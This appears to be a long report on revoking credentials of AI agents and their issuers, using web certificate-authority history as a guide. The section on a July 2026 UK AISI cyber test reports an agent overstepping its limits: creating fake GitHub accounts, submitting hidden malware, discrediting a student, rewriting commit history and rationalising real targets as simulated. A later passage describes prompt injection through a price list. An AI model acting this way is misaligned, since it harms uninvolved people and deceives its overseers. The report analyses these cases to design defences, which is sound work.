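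| | Runs with further calls | Further calls | Calls allowed | Changes to files or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation reached the gateways | 17 of 20 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Revocation stopped at the receiver | 18 of 20 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused it, so the difference between 31 and 344 partly reflects how soon it gave up. In four of the 20 faulty runs, it changed nothing after the revocation, because it either stopped or only read data.

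This is good evidence that the gap exists outside a scripted test, but it is of little use for estimating how much damage an agent would do. The agent completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs, even though nobody revoked its access in 20 of the 60. The model was small and old by late 2026, and a stronger one might have changed much more. The study used one cloud region, one version of Keycloak whose signalling feature was still experimental, and a connector the researchers wrote themselves.

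#### Asking for receipts

The proposed remedy is to wait for evidence from the gateways. A monitoring program starts with a fixed list of gateways, actions and a time period, and reports a revocation as complete only if every gateway has returned a receipt and none of the listed actions took effect. A late receipt doesn't erase an earlier violation. In eight test cases, counting a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave seven false reports of success, and relying on gateway receipts alone gave five. The full check gave none, although the same researchers wrote both the check and the test cases.

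The monitor took under 8 milliseconds to assess a revocation across 1,024 gateways, but nearly four seconds to record all their receipts. A large platform would need faster storage.

It also can't cover a gateway that nobody has listed. This matters a lot between companies, because the furniture maker can list its own gateways but doesn't know how many the hinge supplier has, and probably has no right to ask. A reasonable contract would have the supplier collect receipts from its own gateways and send back one signed confirmation when all of them had blocked the agent. The supplier's server should keep the notice in its queue until then so that it can retry a failed handover.

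### When a gateway can't get an answer

A gateway that loses contact with the source of revocations can fail open, accepting credentials as usual, or fail closed, refusing them until it reconnects. Browsers that used soft-fail revocation checks failed open.

Liu, Tome and colleagues argued that browsers should fail closed because this would warn users of a real danger and push CAs to run more reliable servers. Browser makers replied that the status servers would become attractive targets, since disabling one would make thousands of websites unreachable. Liu, Tome and colleagues answered that content delivery networks could distribute copies of the signed answers. That would help against a flood of traffic, but not against an attacker on the user's own Wi-Fi.

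For agents, failing open is somewhat less dangerous than it was on the web. In the café, the attacker controlled the network of the browser doing the check. When the purchasing agent calls the supplier, the supplier's gateway does the check, usually from a data centre, so a thief who has stolen the agent's key can't normally block the gateway's connection to the issuer. The danger is greater when an agent running on a café network checks the agent it is calling. ANS leaves such an agent exposed, because its fallback from Gold to Silver skips the revocation check.

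Revocation can also fail by accident, without an attacker. In the gateway experiment, a broken link was enough to keep the revoked agent working. The four gateways had no sign of the fault, because they also receive no messages when there are no revocations to process.

Failing closed also has serious drawbacks. Liu, Yu and Zhang simulated ten revocation methods across 1,000 gateways and cut off a fifth of the gateways. Checking every request with the issuer and refusing when no answer came blocked a fifth of legitimate calls and took 600 messages per gateway. Pushing notices to gateways, with a second route for recovering missed ones, took about 8 messages per gateway. This combination let through fewer than one unwanted call per gateway, compared with about 50 for periodically reading a log. But when the researchers cut off half the gateways, it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the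 limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand.

They don't recommend one policy for every case, which seems right. The supplier could set a different rule for each type of action. Its gateway might answer price queries during an outage, accept small orders for up to five minutes after its last contact with the issuer, and refuse a $50,000 order unless it can confirm the agent's status at that moment. For the five-minute rule to work, the issuer has to send a regular signal even when it has revoked nothing. That signal must reach the gateway, because one that stopped at the receiver would not have revealed the fault in the experiment.

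### Sub-agents with borrowed authority

The purchasing agent may have passed some of its authority to other agents before the furniture maker stops it. For example, it may have started a sub-agent to compare shipping quotes and exchanged its access token for a narrower one that the sub-agent could use. Revoking the first token doesn't necessarily cancel the second, because the OAuth standard for token exchange treats the exchange as a one-time event and leaves it to each implementation whether a revocation carries over.

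Expiry may not carry over either. Suppose every token lasts an hour, and each agent exchanges its token for a new one just before it expires. After two exchanges, the third agent's token expires almost three hours after the purchasing agent got the first. Sub-agents that can keep exchanging tokens could keep valid tokens indefinitely. AIMS allows such chains, since an agent may exchange a token made for one transaction for another that works at a different service. AIMS itself has no rule that the new token must expire with the old one.

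The authorization server should therefore never issue a token that expires later than the one it came from. In the example, every sub-agent would then stop within the original hour. Relying on expiry alone may still be too slow, because sub-agents multiply the number of actions. Ten sub-agents working at 2 actions a second would take 6,000 actions during a five-minute delay.

Revocation would be faster if each token also carried an identifier for the original grant of authority. The furniture maker could then revoke the purchasing agent and everything descended from it with one notice, and a gateway could recognise that the notice covered a sub-agent it had never seen before. Liu, Yu and Zhang cite a draft called the Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol that addresses how to invalidate descendants. Their own experiments revoked one grant at a time, so they don't show how well revoking a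 grant also revokes those descended from it.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder to stop. If the sub-agent exchanges its token at the shipping company's authorization server, the shipping company sets the new token's lifetime and decides whether to act on the furniture maker's revocation notices. Reid and colleagues describe this as a loss of unilateral reach, which begins as soon as several organisations share an environment. The furniture maker can still limit the damage by allowing sub-agents to exchange tokens only at companies that have agreed to shorten the new token's lifetime to match the original's and to confirm revocations. For other companies, it can require the purchasing agent to make the call itself.

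## Deciding when a misbehaving agent loses its credential

One night the hinge supplier receives 40 orders signed with the private key of the furniture maker's purchasing agent, all for parts that a furniture maker would never use. A thief may have copied the key. Or the agent may have placed the orders itself, because its model made a mistake or someone fed it hostile instructions. The supplier's records look the same in both cases, since every order has a valid signature.

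The decision to revoke is easy when an agent's key has been stolen. The operator wants the credential revoked, and the real agent can resume work with a new key within minutes. The evidence can also be conclusive. Under ACME, the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses, anyone can make the CA revoke a certificate by signing the request with the certificate's own private key. That signature shows that either the owner wants the revocation or the key has leaked. The Baseline Requirements give a CA 24 hours to revoke after it learns of a leak.

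When an agent misbehaves, someone has to judge what it did and how serious it was. Replacing its key doesn't help, because the same agent would keep misbehaving with the new one.

### Why web CAs stay out of content

Let's Encrypt decided before it opened that it would not judge what websites do. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) pointed out that CAs see little of a website and argued that one strict CA achieves little, because a phisher it turns away can go to a more lenient one. He also worried that once every site needs a certificate, a CA that wrongly refuses one takes the site offline, which he called censorship even when accidental.

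He preferred to leave the job to browsers, which can warn a visitor about a single page within a site. As a concession to critics, Let's Encrypt checked each domain against Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate. It stopped these checks in January 2019.

Virus Bulletin's *Let's Encrypt certificate used in malversiting* (2016) relayed a report that criminals had used one of Let's Encrypt's free certificates in malicious advertising about a month after the service opened to the public. According to Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*, Let's Encrypt had issued thousands of the "PayPal" phishing certificates that Vincent Lynch counted, while all other CAs combined had issued only 461. Some of those CAs refused names like "PayPal", but phishers evidently got their certificates elsewhere. That fits Aas's point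 about lenient CAs, although phishers may have chosen Let's Encrypt because it was free.

His argument applies to some agent issuers better than others. An ANS registration authority sees a domain and a version number, so it knows even less about an agent's conduct than a CA knows about a website. A platform that hosts the agent can see every call it makes, so it can't claim the same ignorance.

### Revoking certificates for malware

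Software publishers also sign their programs, often with certificates from the same CAs, and CAs do revoke these certificates for bad conduct. Windows shows the publisher's name and is more likely to flag unsigned programs, so a valid signature is very useful to someone spreading malware.

Under the CA/Browser Forum's procedure for these cases, the CA had one business day to contact the publisher and request a reply within 72 hours. If the publisher replied, the two agreed on a reasonable revocation date. If the publisher did not reply, the CA revoked the certificate after seven days' notice, unless it could show that revocation would seriously affect the public.

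In practice, CAs were slow to revoke certificates used to sign malware, and they missed many of them. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) found 189 malware samples with valid signatures, made with 111 certificates. CAs had revoked only 27 of the certificates. According to *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), CAs took an average of 171 days to revoke a certificate after the malware appeared. The paper also estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only a little over a third of the abused certificates.

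Some revocations had no effect on the malware because the CA set the revocation date after the malware was signed. Most signed programs carry a timestamp, and Windows continues to accept those signed before the revocation date, so that revoking a stolen key doesn't invalidate years of legitimate software. A CA therefore has to set the date before the first malicious signature.

Short-lived certificates have not solved this. Microsoft's Trusted Signing service issues certificates that last three days, and in March 2025 researchers reported that criminals were using it to sign malware. Because the signatures were timestamped, they remained valid after the certificates expired. In October 2025 Microsoft said it had revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group had used, mainly to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers. The group had obtained them from Trusted Signing and several commercial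 CAs.

An agent's purchase order also remains after the credential that signed it is gone. An issuer that revokes a credential for misconduct should therefore state when the misconduct began, so that suppliers know which orders to review.

### When revocation hurts the innocent

Issuers are most reluctant to revoke when the fault is their own and the customers have done nothing wrong.

On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked the DNS record where a domain owner lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. If a certificate covered ten domains that needed a fresh check, the software could check one of them ten times and skip the rest. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, or 2.6% of those in use. The rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all within five days.

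By the deadline, the certificate authority had revoked about 1.7 million certificates, nearly all of which their owners had already replaced. It gave priority to 445 certificates for domains whose records forbade it to sign. It left more than a million others in place, all due to expire within 90 days, because revoking them would have broken working websites to fix an error that had probably harmed nobody.

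In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had left an underscore out of the instructions it gave some customers for proving control of a domain. Customers had to publish a DNS record with a random name, and the underscore ensured that the name could not belong to an ordinary subdomain, which a domain's owner might let strangers create. The chance of abuse was tiny, but the rules made no exception for low risk, so DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

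One customer, the health-payments company Alegeus, sued on the day of the deadline, and a federal court in Utah temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Other companies that ran critical services said they could not replace theirs in time. DigiCert gave these customers until 3 August, four days after the original deadline.

I think agent issuers should state in their contracts that they may revoke a credential within hours, and which services can get more time, because a court will otherwise settle this under pressure. I also think replacement has to be automatic. Let's Encrypt can now tell a website's software to renew early, so that the new certificate is in place before the old one stops working.

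### A ladder for agents

A supplier that is unsure about an agent needs milder options than revocation. The table lists six steps, with the evidence and the rights each should require.

| Step | Who can act | Evidence | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at one gateway | The service that runs it | Its own suspicion | No warning; the operator can ask the service to reconsider |
| Narrow permissions | The service, or the server that issues access tokens | A risk warning or an unusual pattern | No warning, but tell the operator the new limits |
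| Suspend | The operator, platform or issuer | One documented harmful act, or several independent reports | Reasons within a day; lapses after 72 hours unless a person confirms it |
| Revoke one copy | The operator or issuer | A stolen key, or confirmed harm by that copy | None for a stolen key; otherwise the operator may start a clean copy |
| Revoke a version | The operator, or the issuer if the operator refuses | The same fault in several copies, which someone else has reproduced | A few days' warning if the danger allows; the operator can submit a fixed version |
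| Revoke the operator | The issuer that vouched for it, or a court | Deliberate abuse, or repeated failure to fix a known fault | Written reasons and a chance to reply first; appeal to someone outside the issuer |

The supplier can take the first two steps alone because they affect only its own system, but it should not be able to end the purchasing agent's dealings with everyone else. Clawdentity, an identity system for agents, makes this distinction in its *Revocation Model* documentation. A service can block an agent at its own gateway immediately, but only the agent's owner or the registry's administrator can revoke the agent's identity everywhere. The gateway also returns different error codes for a revoked identity and a valid identity that it doesn't accept, so the operator knows where to complain. However, the registry doesn't have to give a reason for a revocation, and the operator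 can't appeal properly without one.

AIMS (Kasselman et al.) supports the second step because it lets a service respond to a warning of raised risk by reducing an agent's privileges instead of cutting it off. For example, the supplier could lower the purchasing agent's limit from $5,000 to $200 an order. The server that issues access tokens can also ask a person to approve larger orders through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. A click inside the agent's own interface doesn't count as approval.

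Suspension is harder to copy from the web, because the Baseline Requirements forbid CAs to use X.509's reversible "hold" status for website certificates. Courtney and colleagues include a reversible step called suppression, which removes an agent from search services. The agent's certificates stay valid, so a buyer that already has the agent's address could still connect. With short-lived credentials, an issuer can suspend an agent properly by refusing to renew its credential, and lift the suspension by renewing again.

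The last three steps need credentials that distinguish copies, versions and operators. Revoking an ANS registration stops every copy of that version, including ten thousand that are behaving properly. ANS also has no appeals process yet and leaves dispute arbitration to a future paper on governance.

Sometimes nobody has the power to carry out a step. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, a supplier can block the agent but may find no issuer willing to consider its complaint.

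### Five thousand innocent agents

Suppose an issuer monitors a million agents, of which 100 are bad, with a detector that catches 99% of bad agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. The detector flags 99 bad agents and about 5,000 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the agents it flags are bad.

A person who spent 15 minutes on each case would need about 1,275 hours, or eight months of full-time work. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the number of innocent agents flagged to about 25 and still confirm 98 bad ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. The mistakes would probably be related, because an agent that tests other companies' security with their permission looks like an attacker to most detectors.

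The detector does much better on agents that someone has complained about. If 1% of those agents are bad, about two in three of the ones it flags will be bad. So an issuer should start from complaints where it can, rather than scan every agent.

The right response also depends on how much it costs operators who did nothing wrong. If each bad agent would steal $5,000, stopping 99 of them saves $495,000. A five-minute pause that costs each of about 5,000 innocent operators $2 does about $10,000 of damage and is well worth it. A permanent revocation that costs each of them $2,000 in lost business does about $10 million of damage, so the same alarm is far too weak to justify it.

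ANS guards against false reports by requiring findings from more than one monitor, and the registration authority must then verify those findings itself. This works because the monitors report mismatches between live records and the log, which anyone can check. It wouldn't work for a complaint that an agent lied during a negotiation. Also, two monitors that use the same detector would make the same mistakes.

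### An agent that someone tricked

Suppose a thief hides an instruction in a price list, and it makes a purchasing agent send 4,000 hinges to the thief's address. Revoking the agent's key does little good, because under AIMS the trick shouldn't have exposed the key.

The operator should stop that copy of the agent, since the hostile text may still be in its working memory, and start a clean one. It should also check every other copy that read the same price list. Until the operator has a fix, the supplier may impose tighter limits, because the next loss could be the supplier's. If the same trick works again, the version is at fault. If the operator knows about the weakness and does nothing, the final step of escalation is justified.

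An investigator who sees only an agent's actions can't tell whether the agent was tricked or its operator is dishonest. A competitor could therefore plant instructions that make a rival's agents misbehave until an issuer revokes their credentials. An AIMS log doesn't have to include the text the agent read. Operators should keep that text too, at least for actions that spend money, because it may be their only way to show that the agent was tricked.

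### Coming back under a new name

ANS requires little of a new agent beyond a domain, which can cost about $10 a year, so an operator whose agent has lost its registration can register a new agent the same day.

A ban works better if it is tied to an identifier that the operator can't easily replace. An ANS registration can include the operator's Legal Entity Identifier, which lets scoring services combine the operator's record across all its domains. If a platform registers an agent for a customer, the identifier is the customer's, so an issuer could ban that customer without punishing the platform's other customers. But the field is optional, and an operator with a bad record would leave it blank.

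Even registering a company is cheap, as Ian Carroll showed with "Stripe, Inc". When criminals began to abuse Trusted Signing, Microsoft already required a company to be at least three years old to get a certificate in its name, but individuals could apply without that history.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to show that if people can change their names for free, a group can't punish bad behaviour without also treating newcomers with suspicion, which disadvantages the honest ones. Entry fees help, but may shut out people who can't afford them. For agents, low starting limits that rise after several successful orders seem fairer than high fees.

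Issuers could also share lists of operators they have excluded, which would deal with the problem of Aas's lenient issuer. This would be dangerous unless operators had a right to have errors corrected, because one issuer's mistake would lead the others to exclude an innocent company.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw an agent do several of these things to real people. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the open internet and some of the developers' safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

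In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, using several accounts it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a Texas student warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit the student from another fake account. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also rewrote the code's history and passed off the malware as an accident. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

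| What agents did | Would a credential have helped? |
|---|---|
| Opened several GitHub accounts | Yes, if GitHub had required every account to show who was behind it |
| Submitted hidden malware | No, because a credential doesn't describe what code does |
| Endorsed the change from fake accounts | Yes, on the same condition, since all the accounts would have led to AISI |
| Rewrote the code's history | No, but an independent record of changes would have |
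| Published an account's login details for other agents to reuse | Yes, if each credential had depended on a key that the model couldn't reach |
| Considered a fresh identity after being challenged | Only if a ban would have followed the operator |

The condition in the first row is hard to meet. The agent used ordinary accounts, and no agent identity system can expose an agent that never presents its credential. GitHub could close the gap by requiring everyone to prove their identity, but many people have good reasons to contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms. A less drastic option is to show maintainers which accounts have a verified person or operator behind them. Maintainers could then discount praise for a change when it comes from three unverified strangers.

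A credential would have helped most by telling people who to contact. The unauthorised actions ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI learned of them only when its own security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. The people on GitHub had no way to know that a British government laboratory was running the account. If a credential had named AISI as the operator, the student could also have reported the malware to AISI.

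It can also be hard to separate a stolen key from bad conduct. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent publishing login details for an account, which agents in other runs then found and used. If the issuer had treated this as an ordinary leak and only replaced the password, the agent could have published the new one. The right response was to disable the account and stop the agent.

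People did take some of the steps on the ladder. The maintainer blocked the change. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and shut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. GitHub then helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI had opened the internet to agents so that they could download tools. The most useful step would have been to set up a gateway beforehand that allowed downloads but blocked new accounts and outgoing messages, which would have prevented most of the damage to strangers. AISI is now building finer controls of this kind.

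Deciding whether to revoke the version is harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, so the problem was not limited to one faulty copy. But those runs had safeguards switched off that are on for ordinary customers. They justify stopping Mythos 5 in that configuration, but are much weaker evidence against a bookkeeping agent that uses the same model with its safeguards on. If a credential gives only the model's name, nobody can tell from it which configuration an agent is running.

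Banning one model might not have achieved much either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, starting each model just before the malicious change went in. Six of the seven models frequently continued the attack, even in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. This doesn't show that all six would have started the attack, because it was already under way when they took over. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected that someone was testing it.

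The replay also shows why warnings should go to the operator and not the agent. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

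An agent's account of its own conduct is poor evidence in an appeal. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors that read it. Whoever hears the appeal should rely on records from GitHub and the operator's gateway, which the agent did not write.

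AISI itself would keep its credential under the ladder's rules. It made a serious misjudgement about internet access, but it stopped the agents quickly, told the people affected and published what had happened. An issuer could reasonably have restricted what AISI's test agents were allowed to do until the new controls were working.

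## Withdrawing trust from an issuer

An issuer that vouches for thousands of operators may turn out to have signed whatever its partners sent. Some of its credentials are false, but nobody can identify them all. Revoking the known ones does little good, because the issuer will sign the next false one too. Suppliers then have to decide whether to refuse everything it signs, which also shuts out honest operators. Browser makers have faced this decision about CAs repeatedly since 2011.

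### How a root program removes a CA

The removal of a CA usually begins with an incident report. When a CA breaks a rule, root programs expect a first notice in Mozilla's public bug tracker within 72 hours and a full report within 14 days, giving the timeline, the cause and the repairs. Anyone can ask questions there, and researchers and rival CAs often do. Root programs rarely remove a CA for one mistake. They look for repeated faults, repairs the CA never makes, and facts it discloses only when asked.

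A browser maker that loses confidence in a CA can reject all the CA's certificates at once, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. This is the right choice when an attacker may hold certificates that nobody has found. Otherwise, the browser maker can reject only certificates issued after a cutoff date, which gives websites until their next renewal to change CA.

A cutoff works only if the browser can determine when the CA issued a certificate. The CA writes the certificate's start date itself, so a dishonest CA can backdate it. When Chrome removed the CA Entrust in 2024, it relied on timestamps from transparency logs instead, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024).

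### Symantec

Symantec was one of the world's largest CAs in 2015. It had bought several of the oldest ones, including VeriSign and Thawte.

After Google found the false certificate for its own domain, Symantec reported that staff had made 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) says that Google found more in a few minutes using the public logs. Symantec searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

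Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* traces Symantec's practice of issuing test certificates without proper checks back to 2009. Some testers could order certificates through old tools without any review, and the staff who should have checked requests sometimes skipped steps for colleagues. Issuing test certificates for unregistered domains was within the rules until April 2014. Google's main worry was that Symantec could not find its own mistakes after being told to look, and it required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

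#### The partners

On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public mailing list pointed to more suspicious certificates. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that could check applicants and issue certificates under Symantec's name. Mozilla's investigation found that CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and that Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

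Symantec relied mainly on outside audits to supervise its partners, but it reviewed them poorly. One partner, CrossCert, had narrowed its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another, Certisur, apparently never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. A third, Certsuperior, had untrained staff issuing certificates over an insecure network, according to its audit. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these problems but did not check the certificates Certsuperior had already issued.

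Symantec also scanned each day's new certificates automatically. The scan covered technical details such as key length, so it could not show whether a partner had really checked the applicant.

Google wrote in March 2017 that the number of misissued Symantec certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. These figures seem to measure different things, because Mozilla lists 127 confirmed misissuances, and the larger figure roughly matches the total number of certificates issued by Symantec's four partners. The larger figure is arguably the stronger reason to distrust Symantec, because the company could not show which of those certificates were sound. Symantec quickly closed the partner programme and promised to recheck the certificates, but for three of the partners it planned to rely on the partners' own records to find the bad ones.

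Mozilla published each allegation against Symantec, along with Symantec's reply and Mozilla's verdict. In April 2017, it dropped three allegations for lack of evidence, according to *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017). Mozilla also acknowledged that it had failed to object when Symantec's 2015 audits disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had not reviewed system logs. It therefore decided that it could not fairly act on those audits alone.

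#### A removal that took 21 months

Firefox's measurements showed that 42% of its certificate checks involved Symantec's certificates. Google thought this overstated the likely disruption, since busy websites were counted many times, but removing trust in Symantec immediately would still have broken a large part of the web. Some websites also served old devices that recognised few CAs besides Symantec's. Google feared that users who saw errors everywhere would learn to ignore security warnings.

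Google first proposed that Chrome limit the lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted, lowering the maximum in steps from 33 months to nine. After four months of public argument, Google chose a simpler plan, which Markham (2017) forwarded in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Last day on which Symantec's old systems could issue certificates that Chrome would accept |
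| 17 April 2018 | Chrome refuses certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 23 October 2018 | Chrome refuses everything from the old systems |

The oldest certificates lost trust first because Symantec had issued them before it was required to log every certificate, so outsiders could not inspect them all. Google's 2015 logging rule had, in effect, set the cutoff for this first removal.

Mozilla wanted the April step to happen in December 2017. Google decided against using its October release for the step because websites would have too little notice, and against its December release because many companies freeze their systems at the end of the year. The next two releases were also too close to the holidays.

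Symantec had agreed to let an independent company issue its certificates while it rebuilt its systems. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) reports that Symantec chose DigiCert, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding. This made DigiCert the obvious replacement for Symantec's customers.

Many websites were still slow to replace their certificates. In October 2018 Mozilla postponed its own final step in withdrawing trust by several weeks, because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used affected certificates. In Mozilla's bug tracker, a user asked whether the removal of trust explained an empty map on a transit website and an error on a Texas driver-licence page.

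For most of those 21 months, browsers kept accepting certificates from systems that browser makers considered unreliable. No attacker is known to have exploited this. If someone had stolen one of Symantec's signing keys, browser makers would have had to choose between breaking much of the web and leaving every website open to impersonation.

### WoSign, TrustCor, Entrust and later cases

From January 2016, CAs could no longer issue certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function that researchers expected someone to break. WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept issuing them and dated them December 2015. It had also bought the Israeli CA StartCom without telling Mozilla, although Mozilla's rules required it to. Mozilla and Google refused certificates dated after 21 October 2016 from both companies. This cutoff relied on the dates in the certificates, and WoSign had already falsified some, so Mozilla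 threatened immediate removal if it found any more backdating.

Mozilla refused certificates from TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, if they were dated after 30 November 2022, although nobody had shown that TrustCor had issued a false one. Researchers and the *Washington Post* had reported that TrustCor shared officers with a company whose code collected data from people's phones, and that TrustCor had links to an American surveillance contractor. TrustCor disputed the conclusions, but Mozilla decided that the risk of keeping TrustCor in its root store outweighed any benefit to users.

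Entrust's errors were mostly small. In March 2024 it found that more than 26,000 EV certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. This endangered nobody, but the rules called for revocation within five days. Entrust at first argued against revoking them and kept issuing more with the same fault. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traced its persistent problems back to 2020. A few hours after that newsletter appeared, Google announced a date after which it would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed, and in January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

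Google then refused certificates that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary issued after 31 July 2025, again for repeated failures. Some removals in 2026 were unrelated to misconduct. Firmaprofesional accepted its September cutoff because its certificates did not fit Chrome's rule on separate roots. Mozilla also retires roots by age, and it scheduled those with keys created in 2006 and 2007 to be retired in April 2026. These routine removals give everyone involved useful practice.

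| CA | Main complaint | Warning before browsers refused new certificates |
|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Backdating and a hidden purchase | None |
| Symantec, 2017 | Unsupervised partners | 4 months, and 15 before the final removal |
| TrustCor, 2022 | Ownership and conduct | None |
| Entrust, 2024 | Small failures and slow responses | 4½ months |
| Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | 2 months |

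Browser makers doubted the honesty of WoSign and TrustCor and withdrew trust from them without warning. They mostly doubted the competence of the other issuers, and gave those issuers' customers time to move to another issuer.

### What made removal possible

When Symantec reported 23 test certificates, Google used the public Certificate Transparency logs to show that there were more, and anyone who doubted Google could check the same entries. Without the logs, outsiders would have had to rely on the two companies' own accounts.

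Only the few companies that run root programs had to agree to remove a CA. Its customers could switch to another one because dozens of CAs sell interchangeable certificates in the same format.

How quickly a CA can be removed depends on how quickly its customers replace their certificates. A website that uses an automated service can often change CA by editing one setting, while others install certificates by hand. Entrust's customers could also delay the change by getting a new certificate just before the cutoff of 11 November 2024. Certificates could last up to 398 days at the time, so that one could have worked until mid-December 2025. With a 47-day maximum, the last certificates issued before the cutoff would expire in under seven weeks. For agents with credentials that last an hour, the removal would take an hour, provided that their operators had another issuer to switch to.

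### Objections to browser makers as judges

Hardman's *Where Trust Bottoms Out* describes a handful of browser makers as the final judges of which CAs deserve trust. These companies are unelected, and a CA they remove has no outside body to appeal to. Their power extends far enough that TrustCor lost its business without any proof of a bad certificate. Even after Symantec's long public hearing, Google skipped its usual approval process and called the removal a "product-level decision".

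Google is also a CA, so it judges its own competitors. When it removed Symantec's roots, it made an exception for a few intermediate certificates under those roots that were run by Apple and Google itself. The exception was defensible, because both companies had separate audits and Symantec did not control their systems, but Google was still deciding whether to trust its own certificates. Hardman gives a milder example from May 2026, when Google Cloud told customers to accept all of Google's roots before it changed the certificates on many of its services.

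These are serious complaints, but the alternatives look worse. The DigiNotar case showed the risk of having a government supervise a CA that it also depends on. Browser makers have at least published their reasons for removing CAs, and few, if any, of those removals now look like mistakes.

Removals also never reach many devices. A phone that no longer gets updates keeps its list of CAs for as long as it works. Google could not apply the Entrust cutoff in Chrome on iPhones, because Apple's rules make Chrome use Apple's list there.

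Programs other than browsers may be worse off, and their situation matters more for agents. Much server software relies on a plain file of root certificates, which can include or leave out a root but can't specify a cutoff date. In June 2020 the Linux distribution Debian deleted Symantec's roots from its shared file, then restored them the same month because other software had stopped working. A supplier whose gateway uses such a file would likewise have to trust all of an issuer's certificates or none of them.

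### Who could remove an agent issuer

Each gateway keeps its own list of issuers, so nobody can currently remove an issuer from every list. Two of the proposals for agent identity include plans for doing so, and one research project has simulated part of the problem.

#### The Agent Name Service's future federation

Courtney and colleagues leave to future work a federation in which many registration authorities would compete under a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum. That is a little worrying, because the Forum has no power to remove a CA.

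Under the draft, each agent's software would download a bundle of root certificates from a Federation Registry. The bundle would cover every compliant authority, so whoever edits it would hold the real power, since they could remove an authority. The draft does not say who that would be, what would count as compliant, or how often agents must fetch a new copy. A promised paper on governance is meant to cover "root CA stewardship".

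A buyer could fairly easily refuse registrations that a failed authority made after a certain date, because every entry in the ANS log records the time and the authority that made it. Earlier registrations might take a while to expire, since the sample registration in the draft lasts seven months.

The danger is greater in the first phase, when the software installs the root of only one authority. If that authority failed and its root were removed, nobody would accept any agent's identity certificate, and no other authority could issue new ones. Buyers could still check the supplier's web certificate, but that is only the Bronze level.

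#### Drake's governance authority

Drake covers removal in more detail. A governance authority would accredit registrars and could suspend them or end their accreditation. A removed registrar could no longer issue credentials, but the agents it had registered would keep their identities.

Suppose the furniture maker's registrar loses its accreditation:

1. The central registry records that the agent has no registrar.
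2. The hinge supplier must look up an agent's current registrar before accepting its credential, so it refuses any new credential from the old one. Drake suggests that credentials last about five minutes.
3. The furniture maker picks another registrar, and the agent signs a transfer request with its own key.
4. The registry checks the signature and completes the transfer. The old registrar cannot block it.

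This is much better than what Symantec's customers went through, because the agent keeps its identifier and history, and software could handle most of the process. Hardman favours a related idea: computing an agent's identifier from its first key, so that no issuer can take it away. Under either system, somebody still has to vouch that the identifier belongs to the furniture maker.

However, a transfer changes only the registrar. If the old registrar had labelled software keys as hardware keys, the false labels could move with the agents. The authority may attach warnings to the affected records, but Drake doesn't require the new registrar to repeat the original checks. A dishonest registrar could also do permanent harm by enrolling somebody else's device, because the registry never releases a device for a second identity.

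The authority does not exist yet. Drake's draft explicitly does not set it up or give it any powers, and leaves membership, funding and the rules for removal to a companion document. Until the authority exists, change control over the identifiers stays with Drake, whose company, 1id.com, is a registrar.

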